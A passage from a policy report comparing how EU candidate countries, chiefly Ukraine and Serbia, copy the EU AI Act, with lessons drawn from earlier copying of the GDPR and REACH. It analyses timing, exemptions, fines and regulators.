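If a candidate had copied the rules into national law in late 2025, dates included, the duties for hiring tools and credit scoring would have started on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, is dated 8 July, so the candidate's parliament would have had 25 days to change that law. Montenegro's data protection law took 15 days to enter into force after the final vote. On that schedule, the parliament would have had ten days to draft, debate and pass the amendment.

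If it had missed the date, its firms would have faced high-risk duties 16 months before their competitors in the EU. Without the delayed technical standards, they would also have had more difficulty proving that they met the requirements. The law would have differed from the EU's in other ways too, such as its treatment of machinery.

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and a careful ministry would have held back from then on. Only two months earlier, Brown had suggested that candidates pace their own alignment by the Act's milestones of August 2026 and August 2027, advice that the proposal made out of date. Norway lost time this way with its second public consultation.

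Drafters can remove most of this risk with one clause. The national law can start each duty when the matching EU duty starts, or let the government set the date by decree, instead of fixing a date itself. Referring only to an EU date transfers much less power than referring to the whole Act, so a constitutional court should find it easier to accept.

### The dispute over waiting

Some Ukrainian politicians see the Act itself as the danger. At the June committee meeting, the MP Kira Rudyk argued that it over-regulates and makes it harder for the EU to compete with the United States and China. She wanted a Ukrainian law without those restrictions, and asked whether the Commission now accepted this criticism. Kachka answered that this was more Ukraine's problem than the EU's. He had received no signal that the EU would ask for less, and he expected the current deregulation mostly to replace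 some rules with others. He said that to join, Ukraine should match the rules as fully as it can, ideally 100 per cent.

Later in the meeting he sounded more flexible. He suggested that Ukraine could have its own model as long as it fitted the EU's "socket", and that the Act's foundations, such as data protection and consumer protection, would outlast its current wording. His argument supports pre-formulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the 100 per cent, because a law that respects the foundations can still fail an article-by-article comparison.

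A Ukrainian expert raised another objection in August, arguing that the EU wrote its rules for peaceful uses of AI and ignored the demands of war, according to Статус's *Європейські закони про ШІ не підходять Україні* (2026). The Act does not cover security and defence, as the parliament's research service points out, so the objection mainly concerns products with both civilian and military customers.

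The most concrete argument for caution is the cost to business. Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Ukrainian think tank, estimates that the Act would cost Ukrainian firms tens of millions of euros in total over three to five years if 10 to 15 per cent of the country's AI companies develop high-risk AI. Ukraine has more than 240 such companies, in a market worth nearly $420 million in 2025. He expects the other firms to face mostly organisational and legal work, "less about money and more about discipline and time". European Pravda summarised his column in *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026).

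If 10 to 15 per cent of the 240 firms are high-risk, that is 24 to 36 firms. If the total were €30 million and 30 high-risk firms bore all of it, each would pay about €1 million, which is a lot for a start-up. Spread over four years, the same €30 million would be about 2 per cent of the market's annual value. Both results depend on the assumed share of high-risk firms, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

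The estimate also overstates the cost a Ukrainian law would add, because many of these companies export or plan to, and the Act already covers what they sell in the EU. The extra cost falls on firms that sell only at home. The same reasoning weakens the argument that Ukraine needs the law to keep its access to the EU market. A Ukrainian firm gets that access by complying with the Act, whether or not Ukraine has a similar law.

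Yukhymenko favours a middle course. He considers alignment inevitable but sees the EU's delay as a chance to do it without haste, since strict rules introduced too early could stifle a young industry. Krivokapić and Muftić worry more about the gap before accession. They warn that when accession is distant, a government may adopt national rules that depart from the EU's approach and threaten fundamental rights, and that some governments benefit from having no rules at all. The MP Viktoriia Podhorna gave the committee a different reason to move early. She said AI changes so fast that a law aimed at 2028 will be out of date by then, so Ukraine should amend its rules in step with the EU and go further on job losses and disinformation.

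The two camps disagree less when the Act's rules are considered separately. The bans and the duty to disclose a chatbot already apply in the EU, need no technical standards and cost little to follow, so a candidate country gains by copying them now. The high-risk rules account for most of the cost, and their start date has already moved once. A candidate loses little by waiting for the standards before copying these rules, provided that it uses the time to hire and train the supervisors.

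## Check the copy against the original: Serbia's draft AI law

Serbia's draft AI law would fine a company up to 2 million dinars, about €17,000, for selling a banned AI system. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for the same offence at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The two texts ban nearly the same systems, so comparing only their headings would not reveal the difference in fines.

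### Five questions for every clause

To check a copy properly, take one duty at a time and put the same five questions to the EU text and to the draft:

1. **Who is bound?** Read the definitions and the exemptions. An exemption can empty a duty without changing a word of it.
2. **What triggers the duty?** The trigger may be a use, an event or a computing threshold, and there is usually a start date.
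3. **What must they do?** Compare the verbs. "Document a risk" asks for much less than "reduce a risk".
4. **Who supervises?** Look for a named body, its power to obtain evidence, and who appoints its head.
5. **What does a breach cost?** Note the highest fine and whether the supervisor can stop sales.

For Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, the trigger is a model's high-impact capabilities and the supervisor is the AI Office. If a national copy omits any of the five answers, the duty probably won't work.

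Checking the EU text against the draft first shows what the drafters left out, which a reader who starts from the draft would miss. Going through the draft afterwards shows what they added, which can cost firms a good deal.

It also helps to ask why each difference exists. Some are unavoidable because Serbian law cannot give the EU's AI Office powers in Serbia. Others arose because the EU amended the Act after the drafters copied it. The rest are the drafters' own choices, and a public consultation is the time to challenge them.

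### The text available for checking

Serbia's science ministry has a working version of the law but no official draft. The fullest public account of it is *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji*, a June 2026 overview by NALED, a Serbian business association that belongs to the group drafting the law. When NALED wrote the overview, the group had met once and members had sent in comments, so NALED warns that the provisions may change.

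The head of its innovation unit, Irena Đorđević Šušić, described the draft as a mirror image of the European act, according to Dan's *Srbija bi do kraja godine mogla dobiti prvi zakon o AI* (2026). The overview is good evidence of what the draft contains, but it is a ten-page guide for businesses, so a provision it omits may still be in the draft.

### Who is bound, and from when

On the first question, the draft closely follows the AI Act. It covers providers of AI systems and models on the Serbian market, importers, distributors and professional users. It also covers foreign providers whose systems people use in Serbia, such as a chatbot company with no office there. Foreign providers must appoint a legal representative in Serbia, much as the AI Act requires many non-EU providers to appoint one in the EU.

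NALED lists six exemptions: testing before release, pure scientific research, military and security uses, foreign states and international bodies working with Serbia, personal use, and open-source systems with some exceptions. All six have a counterpart in Article 2 of the Act.

The draft's eight banned practices also match the Act's original eight, including the rule that police who use live facial recognition without a court order in an emergency must seek approval within 24 hours. The list lacks the EU's newer bans on AI-made sexual images because of timing. The European Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus, which added them, on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU's *Pojednostavnjenje provedbe usklađenih pravila o umjetnoj inteligenciji* (2026)), five days after Dan's report on the Serbian draft.

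The start dates differ more. The Serbian law would enter into force eight days after publication, and companies would have 12 months to make existing systems comply. If the government published it on 31 December 2026, that period would end on 8 January 2028, five weeks after the EU's high-risk duties start for uses such as hiring. For medical devices, the EU's duties start in August 2028, about seven months after the Serbian deadline. The AI Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and NALED mentions no such relief.

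The problem is worse for new systems. The draft requires providers to register high-risk systems before putting them into use, and the most sensitive ones also need a certificate from an accredited laboratory or institute. But the new AI agency would have 12 months to set up the register and get the first of these bodies accredited. Unless the final text delays these requirements, a company could be unable to legally launch a new diagnostic tool for the first year.

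### Where the high-risk rules differ

Most of the duties on high-risk systems are the Act's own. The differences are in the details, and they go in both directions.

- **Logs.** Providers would have to keep automatic logs for at least ten years. The Act requires ten years for technical documentation but only six months for logs. For a busy credit-scoring tool, that could mean storing twenty times as many records, many of them about named customers.
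- **Incidents.** In the draft, a provider has two days to report an incident that threatens lives or causes mass harm, and the clock starts when the incident happens. In the Act it starts when the provider becomes aware of it. A Serbian provider that learned of an accident on the third day would already be late.
- **Rights assessments.** Public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The Act requires the same of banks that score customers' credit and of some insurers. A Belgrade bank would apparently escape this duty until Serbia joined the EU.
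- **Health care.** The draft adds it to the list of high-risk fields, with tools for diagnosis, screening and triage. The Act reaches most of these through the EU's rules on medical devices.

The agency would also issue its own confirmation for each high-risk system after seeing the certificate. In the EU, providers sign a declaration of conformity themselves. NALED does not mention recognition of checks already done in the EU. Without such recognition, a French company would have to certify the same product twice, even though the law is meant to bring Serbia closer to the single market.

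### Does the draft contain frontier safety duties?

The draft copies the Act's two categories, general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk. NALED describes models with systemic risk as extremely large generative models with high computing capacity and worldwide use, whose misuse or failure could destabilise markets, threaten security or enable mass manipulation. Its description includes no computing threshold.

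If the legal definition matches this description, its trigger is weaker than the EU AI Act's. The Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is based on training, so it can apply before anyone has used the model, while a test of worldwide use applies only after the model has spread. The agency would also have to decide case by case what counts as extremely large, and a developer could dispute each decision.

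By NALED's account, providers of general-purpose models would then have to register each model with the agency before release, keep its technical documentation up to date, publish a detailed summary of the training content, and pass information to firms that build the model into high-risk systems. They would also have to respect copyright when they collect training data. The registration duty is a Serbian addition. The duty to pass on information is narrower than the Act's, which covers firms that build any kind of AI system on the model.

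All of these duties apply to general-purpose models as a whole. NALED lists nothing extra for systemic-risk models. The four duties in Article 55 compare like this:

| Article 55 duty | In NALED's account of the Serbian draft |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Not listed; documentation must describe the testing that took place |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Not listed for models; risk management applies to high-risk systems |
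| Report serious incidents | Listed for systems; reports go to the science ministry |
| Secure the model and its infrastructure | Not listed for models; information security applies to high-risk systems |

The draft's incident rule refers to a "system" and covers faults that cause death, serious injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A developer whose model weights were stolen would apparently have nothing to report, because no system would have failed and nobody would have been hurt yet. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers report serious security breaches of this kind to the AI Office.

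Only the full text can show whether the drafters left Article 55 out, because NALED might have skipped duties that no Serbian company is likely to owe. But two other facts suggest that the duties are missing. The list of fines has no entry for models, and Marija Gnjatović, state secretary at the science ministry, said in June that the law would regulate the risks of using AI rather than the technology itself, according to B92's *Srbija uskoro dobija prvi zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026). Article 55 would fit poorly in such a law because it applies to a developer whatever its customers do with the model.

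If the duties are missing, the "systemic risk" category has no consequences in Serbia. Leaving Article 55 to Brussels is defensible and follows from the SHARE Foundation's advice on copying shared laws. But then the draft should also leave out the category, because it suggests a protection that the law does not provide.

### Convert the fines

The draft treats breaches as misdemeanours. At the exchange rate of June 2026, about 117 dinars to the euro, the fines for companies look like this:

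| Breach | Serbian draft | AI Act ceiling for a large firm | Ratio of the fixed maximums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned system | 200,000–2,000,000 dinars (€1,700–17,000) | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 1 to 2,050 |
| High-risk duties | 100,000–1,000,000 dinars (€850–8,500) | €15 million or 3% | 1 to 1,760 |
| False or incomplete information | Up to 2,000,000 dinars (€17,000) | €7.5 million or 1% | 1 to 440 |
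| Duties on general-purpose models | None listed | €15 million or 3% | – |

The gap between the fines is widest for the largest companies. For a foreign developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the Act's maximum fine for a banned system would be €1.4 billion, while the Serbian maximum equals about 27 seconds of the developer's revenue. Assuming a legal representative in Belgrade costs €50,000 a year, ignoring the law and paying the top fine once a year would be cheaper than appointing one.

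For a very small firm, the maximum fines under the Act and the Serbian draft can be about the same. The Act limits fines for small businesses to the lower of its fixed and turnover-based amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €240,000 faces a ceiling of 7 per cent, or about €17,000, which is also the Serbian maximum. The draft would therefore deter a Serbian start-up of that size about as much as the Act does, but it would hardly deter a large American developer.

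The explanation is probably Serbia's general law on misdemeanours, which normally caps fines on companies at 2 million dinars. Drafters can avoid the cap by treating the payment as an administrative measure instead of a misdemeanour fine. Serbia's competition law already does this, and lets the competition authority order a company to pay up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue.

The agency's stronger sanction is its power to withdraw a system from the market or ban it permanently. This is the only sanction in the draft that should worry a foreign developer, but its effect is limited because Serbia has only about 6.6 million people, 1.5 per cent of the EU's population. The government might also hesitate to impose a ban that would take the product away from Serbian companies and public bodies. A large developer is more likely to comply because it has already written most of the documents for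 the EU than because it fears a ban.

Low fines could also affect Serbia's payment from the EU. They were a factor in the monitors' verdict on its information-security law. The condition for the AI law is looser but still requires enforcement structures.

### Montenegro copied the percentage

Montenegro's new data protection law is a useful comparison because it is also an applicant's copy of an EU regulation. Its duties are at least as close to the GDPR's as those in Serbia's draft are to the AI Act's. The clearest difference is in the fines. Montenegro's run up to 4 per cent of turnover, the same as the GDPR's. For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €800 million, compared with €17,000 under Serbia's draft.

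So a small applicant can write EU-sized fines into its law, though Montenegro has yet to show that it will impose them. In AI law, the nearest comparison is Ukraine's May draft. Like Serbia's, it covers model providers and so passes the first of the five questions. Serbia's draft is weaker on the later questions.

### What the critics found

The sharpest public criticism comes from Ana Toskić Cvetinović of the civil-society organisation Partners Serbia, in the Vreme article *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* (6 October 2026). She agrees that the working version looks almost copied from the Act, but says the drafters left out, "not quite accidentally", the parts that matter most in Serbia, where the rule of law and independent institutions are weak.

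**The defence exemption** is Toskić Cvetinović's biggest complaint. The drafters copied it too closely from the AI Act, which leaves out military uses because defence is a matter for the member states, and each can make its own rules. Serbia's law is already the national law, so the same wording means that no AI rules apply to military uses. She points to a drone factory that opened in Belgrade in cooperation with Israel as a reason to regulate the field.

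Her argument is right about the effect, but it doesn't show that Serbia is out of line with the EU. Serbia could join with the exemption in place, and the Act doesn't require members to regulate military AI. The exemption's wording deserves more attention. The Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, while NALED describes the Serbian exemption as covering "military and security purposes". If the draft drops "exclusively", or if "security" includes ordinary police work, Serbia's exemption is wider than the Act's.

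**The agency's independence.** The government would appoint the agency's director and approve its budget, so Toskić Cvetinović concludes that the agency could not be independent. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but it does not forbid ministers from appointing their heads. Denmark gave this role to its digital agency, which is part of a ministry.

The Act does go further where police, border guards or courts use high-risk AI. The supervisor must then be the data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees of independence, which rules out an agency under the government's control. NALED names the data protection commissioner as one of several other supervisors, alongside the science ministry and two inspectorates. So the clause to look for in the official draft is one that gives the commissioner sole charge of these uses.

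The state also develops and uses AI, so the agency would have to supervise its own funder, the government. At NALED's June event, an official from the government's IT office spoke of state-owned supercomputers, and a researcher described a system that removes names from court decisions (NALED).

**Civil society and academia** have a clear role in the Act but are missing from the working version, according to Toskić Cvetinović. The Act includes them mainly through an advisory forum and a scientific panel, both EU bodies. A drafter who deleted every EU body would have deleted these too, perhaps unintentionally. Serbia could fix this by reserving seats for them on the advisory AI council that the draft creates.

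She also finds weaker protection for sensitive data, such as health and welfare records, than in the Act or in current Serbian law. At the same time, the government is rewriting its data protection law, which would grow from 102 to 175 articles, according to IAPP's *Serbia's draft personal data protection law*. Toskić Cvetinović says the new draft limits people's rights when someone processes their data for AI, and she suspects a coordinated attempt to lower the standard. The two drafts fit that suspicion, but one ministry may simply have wanted to help the AI industry and another gone along with it.

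### What the ministry and industry say

The ministry made its public case for the law before Vreme's article appeared. Gnjatović has argued that Serbia needs the law because every sector now uses AI, and that a human will always make the final decision. In August she added that the law would protect people's health and safety while supporting start-ups, Blic reported in *Zakon o veštačkoj inteligenciji biće usvojen do decembra ove godine* (2026). She presented the new regulator and the register of AI systems as safeguards, which leaves open who controls the regulator.

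Industry worries about too much regulation. Neda Trifunović of the start-up Reputeo warned at the June event that excessive rules without incentives could slow innovation. Đorđević Šušić welcomed the planned sandbox and wanted access to be quick and, where possible, free for start-ups. NALED intends to use the working group to press for a balance between protection and innovation.

The answers to the five questions suggest that both camps are partly right. The ten-year rule for logs and the extra confirmation from the agency go beyond EU requirements and would burden small Serbian firms. But the fines are too low to trouble a large foreign company, and the state has kept the power to appoint the regulator.

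### Still a working version in December

SHARE Foundation's *Napredne tehnologije u Srbiji* (2026) reports that the ministry had announced a draft for March 2025 but had not presented one by January 2026. In August Gnjatović promised that Serbia would adopt the law by December. In October Vreme reported that only the working version existed, with elections approaching. No official draft appears to have followed by early December.

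The promise is now almost impossible to keep if the draft gets a proper consultation. The government consulted on the data protection draft for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September. A consultation of the same length on the AI law, starting on 7 December, would run until 18 January 2027. The text would then need the government's approval and a vote in parliament, and Đorđević Šušić expects the EU to confirm the final version as well. Parliament could pass the law faster under an urgent procedure, but the law would then probably keep the weaknesses that Partners Serbia found.

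The government also has a slower timetable. Under its AI strategy for 2025–2030, the law is planned to take effect by the end of 2027 (Šokinjov, *Pravni i etički principi regulisanja veštačke inteligencije*). That date looks realistic, and it would let the drafters copy the amended Act, with the new bans and later deadlines, instead of the version they started from.

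## Test the channel on data protection law

Serbia has copied an EU regulation before. In November 2018 its parliament passed a data protection law that is "largely an adapted translation of the GDPR", according to the *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance* (2026), which comes from the office that enforces the law.

The GDPR, or General Data Protection Regulation, is the EU's law on how organisations may collect and use information about people. Like the AI Act, it is directly applicable only in member states. It has applied since 25 May 2018, which is long enough to see which countries copied it, how fast, and what the copies achieved.

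### When each country copied it

The table counts the years from 25 May 2018 to the day a comparable law started to apply.

| Country | Law or decision passed | Applies from | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EEA** | | | |
| Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | July 2018 | July 2018 | 0.2 |
| **Applicants** | | | |
| Kosovo | January 2019 | March 2019 | 0.8 |
| Serbia | November 2018 | August 2019 | 1.2 |
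| North Macedonia | February 2020 | August 2021 | 3.2 |
| Georgia | June 2023 | March 2024 | 5.8 |
| Albania | December 2024 | Early 2025 | 6.7 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | January 2025 | October 2025 | 7.4 |
| Moldova | July 2024 | August 2026 | 8.2 |
| Montenegro | September 2026 | March 2027 | 8.8 |
| Ukraine | First reading only, November 2024 | – | More than 8.5 |
| **No membership prospect** | | | |
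| Japan | 2018 (extra rules for EU data) | January 2019 | 0.7 |
| Kenya | November 2019 | November 2019 | 1.5 |
| Korea | February 2020 (amendment) | August 2020 | 2.2 |

The GDPR began to apply in the three EEA states 56 days after it did in the EU. National authorities enforce it, so the Joint Committee did not have to decide who would exercise large Commission powers over companies in those states. That question is now delaying the AI Act there. The committee gave the three states' authorities non-voting seats on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities coordinate.

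The median applicant took 6.7 years, counting Ukraine as the slowest. How close an applicant is to membership doesn't explain how quickly it passed a law. Montenegro, the closest to joining, took the longest of those that have passed one, and Kosovo, which is not a candidate, was the quickest.

The dates of the votes make more sense, because the laws passed in two bursts, each after EU membership began to look more likely. Three parliaments passed theirs between November 2018 and February 2020, none did for more than three years after that, and five have done so since June 2023. In 2018 the Commission named 2025 as a possible entry date for Serbia and Montenegro, and Greece and North Macedonia settled their dispute over North Macedonia's name. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU revived enlargement.

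This fits the external incentives model, but with only nine countries, an analyst can explain almost any date after the fact. Serbia and Montenegro had the same promise in 2018, but Montenegro's law will start to apply more than seven years after Serbia's. Kosovo was seeking visa-free travel at the time, a reward separate from a seat in the Council.

### Adequacy decisions pay countries that will never join

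The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU. A company in Paris that wants to process customer records in Seoul needs a legal basis for the transfer. Without an adequacy decision from the Commission, this usually means special contract clauses and a legal assessment. The European Commission's *Data protection adequacy for non-EU countries* defines an adequacy decision as the procedure for determining "whether a country outside the EU offers an adequate level of data protection". If the Commission finds that it does, data can flow to that country almost as if it were a member state.

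The Commission examines the country's law, its regulator and the access its police and intelligence services have to data. The EDPB gives an opinion, representatives of the member governments vote, and the Commission adopts the decision, which it must review at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice requires protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, and it struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020.

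Japan kept its own privacy law and added stricter rules that cover only data arriving from the EU. The EU issued its adequacy decision for Japan in January 2019. Korea had to change more, because its data protection commission was not independent enough. Parliament gave the commission its own enforcement powers in 2020, and the EU's decision followed in December 2021. The EU is still checking, as the EDPB's *Statement 2/2026* (2026) on the first review of that decision shows.

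Under the incentives model, adequacy is a well-designed reward because it arrives within a few years, exporters can estimate its monetary value, and countries that don't meet the standard don't get it. It also requires less copying than accession does. Japan and Korea didn't have to reproduce the GDPR's articles, which partly explains their short lags.

Kenya's reward has been slow to come. The country passed its data protection law in 2019, but the EU's commissioner for justice and Kenya's data commissioner announced progress toward mutual adequacy only in November 2026, in *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026). It would be the first such arrangement between the EU and an African country.

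None of the ten applicants appears to have an adequacy decision, although most now have laws much closer to the GDPR than Japan's law is. The Commission assesses how a country handles data in practice as well as what its law says, and copying the GDPR faithfully into national law doesn't determine what the security services do with people's data.

Türkiye passed a data protection law in 2016, weeks before the EU adopted the GDPR, and modelled it on the older EU directive that the GDPR was about to replace. Although its membership bid has stalled, it started redrafting the law in October 2026 to meet the remaining conditions for visa-free travel to the EU, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye moves to revise data protection legislation in EU visa liberalization push*. A country can therefore still copy EU rules without progress towards membership if another reward remains.

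### Convention 108 had already done the first round

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature in 1981. The convention was the first binding international treaty on data protection. It took effect in 1985 and is open to states outside Europe. Its 55 parties must put basic principles into national law, such as collecting data fairly and for a stated purpose. A later protocol requires an independent supervisor.

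All nine candidate countries joined the convention before the GDPR started to apply, and every applicant already had some kind of privacy law by then. Many of these laws copied EU rules. Montenegro's 2008 law, for example, followed the EU's 1995 directive, according to DataGuidance's *Montenegro*.

So accession did not bring data protection to these countries. The convention lets each state choose its own penalties, and no outside body can fine a company under it. Signing it does help a country's case for adequacy, because under the GDPR's preamble, the Commission should take membership into account.

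### What accession added

The general approximation clause in Serbia's association agreement only requires it to try to align its laws with the EU's. Article 81 sets a firmer duty for data protection, under which Serbia "shall harmonise" its law with the EU's and set up an independent supervisor with enough staff and money. The agreement has no such clause for AI. The wording alone doesn't make a government act quickly, though, since Montenegro's agreement has a matching article.

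ETV reported that Montenegro's government had passed laws on its national security agency and interior ministry that the EU said did not match the GDPR. In February 2026, after months of talks with the European Commission, the government adopted 12 amendments to each law, according to its *Government adopts amendments to the Law on Internal Affairs* (2026).

The interior ministry then sent its draft data protection law to Brussels for comment before parliament voted on it, as European Western Balkans' *Interior Ministry submits Personal Data Protection Law to European Commission* (2026) reported in March. In September the president signed it as one of ten laws, which also covered the courts and public procurement, according to Portal Analitika's *Milatović potpisao ukaze* (2026). He most likely signed so many at once because the country was rushing to close its remaining chapters.

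Linkomies writes in *EU applicant countries need to work on their data protection* that the Commission's yearly reports assess whether each applicant's law matches the GDPR and the EU's directive on police data, and whether its data protection authority is independent and enforces the law. Countries with an EU adequacy decision face a review every few years, and parties to Convention 108 face much less scrutiny.

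Applicants also learn from each other, which the incentives model leaves out. In December 2025, eight staff of Montenegro's data protection authority spent two days with their Serbian colleagues to see how an office works under a GDPR-style law, according to the Serbian office's *Study Visit of Colleagues from Montenegro*.

### How privacy laws spread without accession

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with a privacy law by early 2023, and most of them have never applied to join the EU. A test of whether accession spreads data protection law therefore has to measure how closely the non-applicants' laws resemble EU law.

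In 2012, before the GDPR existed, Greenleaf examined 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten features that European rules had and the OECD's older, looser guidelines lacked, such as limits on sending data abroad. The average law had about seven of the ten. Governments with no prospect of joining the EU were already choosing the stricter model, whether to please EU trading partners or because it was the most complete one available. Counting features can't distinguish these motives.

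Accession therefore had a smaller effect than the applicants' record first suggests. Without it, most of them would probably still have modern privacy laws influenced by European law. Accession added duties nearly identical to the EU's, a named supervisor, and rules for the police.

Companies also changed their behaviour without any new law in their own country. The economist Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after. Websites, including those the GDPR did not legally bind, sharply cut their connections to outside technology firms such as advertising trackers. The study covers a short period and only activity visible in a browser, but it suggests that part of the GDPR's effect abroad did not depend on new national laws.

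### What Serbia's regulator can do with a GDPR copy

Serbia has the longest enforcement record among the candidates. At the end of 2025 the commissioner's office had 132 permanent staff and a yearly budget of 453.6 million dinars, or about €3.9 million. It splits these resources between data protection and disputes over access to public documents. Those disputes made up 70 per cent of the 24,875 cases it opened that year, and only about a fifth of the cases concerned data protection alone.

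The office carried out a record 1,169 data protection inspections in 2025. It asked the courts to punish an offender three times.

Serbian courts decided eight of its older cases at first instance that year. They issued one warning and three fines, and dropped the other four, three of them because the time limit for prosecution had expired. The largest fine on an organisation was 100,000 dinars, about €850, and the fines on all three organisations totalled around €2,100. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

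The cause is the text of Serbia's data protection law, which translates the GDPR's duties but leaves penalties to the misdemeanour system, as the draft AI law does. After seven years, the European Commission's *Serbia 2025 Report* (2025) still found the data protection law's penalties insufficient.

The translation causes other problems too. According to the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection, the law contains mechanisms that don't exist in the Serbian legal system, and it leaves out the GDPR's preamble, which EU judges use to interpret the articles. It also merges the GDPR with the EU's directive on police data, so two sets of rules run side by side. The European Commission found that Serbia was far behind in bringing its other laws into line.

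Orders work much better than fines. In 2025 the office upheld 73 complaints and ordered the organisation concerned to act, and 68 complied. Over the years, courts have upheld 185 of the 195 challenged decisions they have ruled on. Three-quarters of the complaints in 2025 were against public bodies, including 88 against the interior ministry, mostly from people who wanted it to delete old police records. Low fines matter less when the offender is a ministry that the office can order to act.

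State surveillance is the harder test. The Commission reported complaints about spyware on the phones of journalists and activists, and found that the office had announced cases on these attacks but reported no outcome. Tabloids published personal data about people who took part in student protests, and nobody was punished.

The office is legally independent, but the government controls its growth. The finance ministry refused to approve its staffing plan for 2025, which would have allowed more than 150 posts. Yet Serbia had promised the EU a staff of 129 under its action plan for the chapter on courts and fundamental rights, and the office passed that number that year. The accession process got Serbia to meet this easily checked target, but it has so far done less about penalties, which the Commission has also criticised.

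The data protection law, like the draft AI law, requires many foreign companies to appoint a local representative, and some do despite the low fines. The office's list includes Fujitsu General of Japan, the American drug company AVEO and Denmark's Lundbeck, all through the same Belgrade law firm. These companies have regulatory lawyers and a habit of compliance, and the list doesn't show how many others should have appointed a representative but didn't.

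### Authorities in the other applicants

Montenegro's law avoids the weakness in Serbia's penalties, at least on paper. It copies the GDPR's cap on fines as a percentage of turnover and, according to Rijo, also sets a fixed maximum of €2 million, a tenth of the GDPR's. Parliament gave the regulator 90 days to rewrite its statute and six months to set criteria for certifying companies, which is a lot for a small authority to do before the law applies in March 2027.

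North Macedonia's early start did not give it a well-resourced agency. The European Commission's *2025 Communication on EU enlargement policy* (2025) reports that Bosnia and Herzegovina passed its law in a year when most other reforms had stalled. It is too early to judge how the law works.

Georgia is the clearest case of a country whose data protection law moved closer to the EU's while enforcement became less independent, so comparing the legal texts alone would show progress. At the end of 2021, its parliament voted to abolish the State Inspector's Service, which enforced data protection and also investigated abuses by the police, and split its work between two new bodies. Eighteen months later, parliament passed a law modelled on the GDPR. By November 2025, the Commission had found that Georgia's institutions had been "instrumentalised for partisan objectives".

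Enforcement is patchy in EU member states as well as in applicant countries. *GDPR 10 years on* (Hodge, 2026) describes differences between the EU's own regulators as still a problem. Serbia is therefore more fairly compared with a member state where enforcement is weak than with the GDPR as written.

### What carries over to AI

The GDPR's spread to applicant countries is a reasonable guide for the AI Act's bans and high-risk rules, which national authorities mostly enforce. If the high-risk rules took as long to reach applicants as the GDPR took to reach the median applicant, they would start to apply there in about August 2034, 6.7 years after they do in the EU. If Ukraine had an AI law by December 2028, as it plans, it would have moved faster than every applicant did on the GDPR except Kosovo and perhaps Serbia. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and the Act would then apply there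 anyway.

Data protection law is a poor guide to frontier safety duties. Every applicant has hospitals, banks and ministries that hold personal data, so a copied GDPR has plenty to regulate from the first day, and a small office can get results by ordering a ministry to delete a file. A copied Article 55 of the AI Act would need an authority able to evaluate frontier models, even though nobody in the country trains them.

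AI law also has no equivalent of the adequacy decision. Personal data needs permission to leave the EU, and the Commission can give that permission for a whole country through an adequacy decision. A country that adopts a matching AI law gets no such access for its developers. The closest provision is Article 39 of the AI Act, which lets testing bodies in a non-member state certify high-risk systems if that state has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement could save exporters a second round of tests, but general-purpose models don't go through those tests.

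Some of the GDPR's reach came from companies that changed their systems for all their users. Whether AI developers will do the same depends on how much it costs them to run different versions for different markets.

Applicants will again have to copy an EU law that is changing. On 21 October 2026 the member governments agreed a position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the definition of personal data but clarify "pseudonymisation", a way of making data harder to link to a person (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Montenegro's new law defines pseudonymisation in the GDPR's current words. If the European Parliament agrees to the change, Montenegro may have to amend its law soon after it first applies.

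## Test the channel on chemicals law

Chemicals law is a closer test than data protection law for rules that depend on a central EU body, such as the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires companies that make or import a substance to prove it is safe, and a central agency keeps the evidence. Most countries that have tried to copy the whole system have had trouble with that evidence.

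### How REACH works

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) took effect on 1 June 2007. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki runs most of the system.

- **Registration.** A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year sends ECHA a dossier on its hazards and safe uses. Larger quantities require more test data. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and issues a number, without which the company may not sell the substance.
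- **Evaluation.** ECHA examines a sample of dossiers in depth. The minimum was 5 per cent until a 2020 reform raised it to 20 per cent.
- **Authorisation.** For some of the most dangerous substances, such as certain carcinogens, companies need the Commission's permission for each use after a cut-off date.
- **Restriction.** The EU can also limit or ban particular uses for everyone.

Companies that register the same substance must share data and file jointly, as Pirnar (2013) explained to Croatian firms in *REACH-IT practical training*. A lead registrant submits the main dossier, and the others pay for a letter of access, which lets them rely on that dossier's studies. Substances already on the market had to be registered by deadlines in 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending on tonnage and hazard. By the 2018 deadline, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances.

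Article 55 of the AI Act follows a similar principle. The developer tests its own model at its own expense, and a central office can check the work. The comparison is limited, though, because dozens of companies may sell the same solvent, while a frontier model normally has one developer.

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein use ECHA's register

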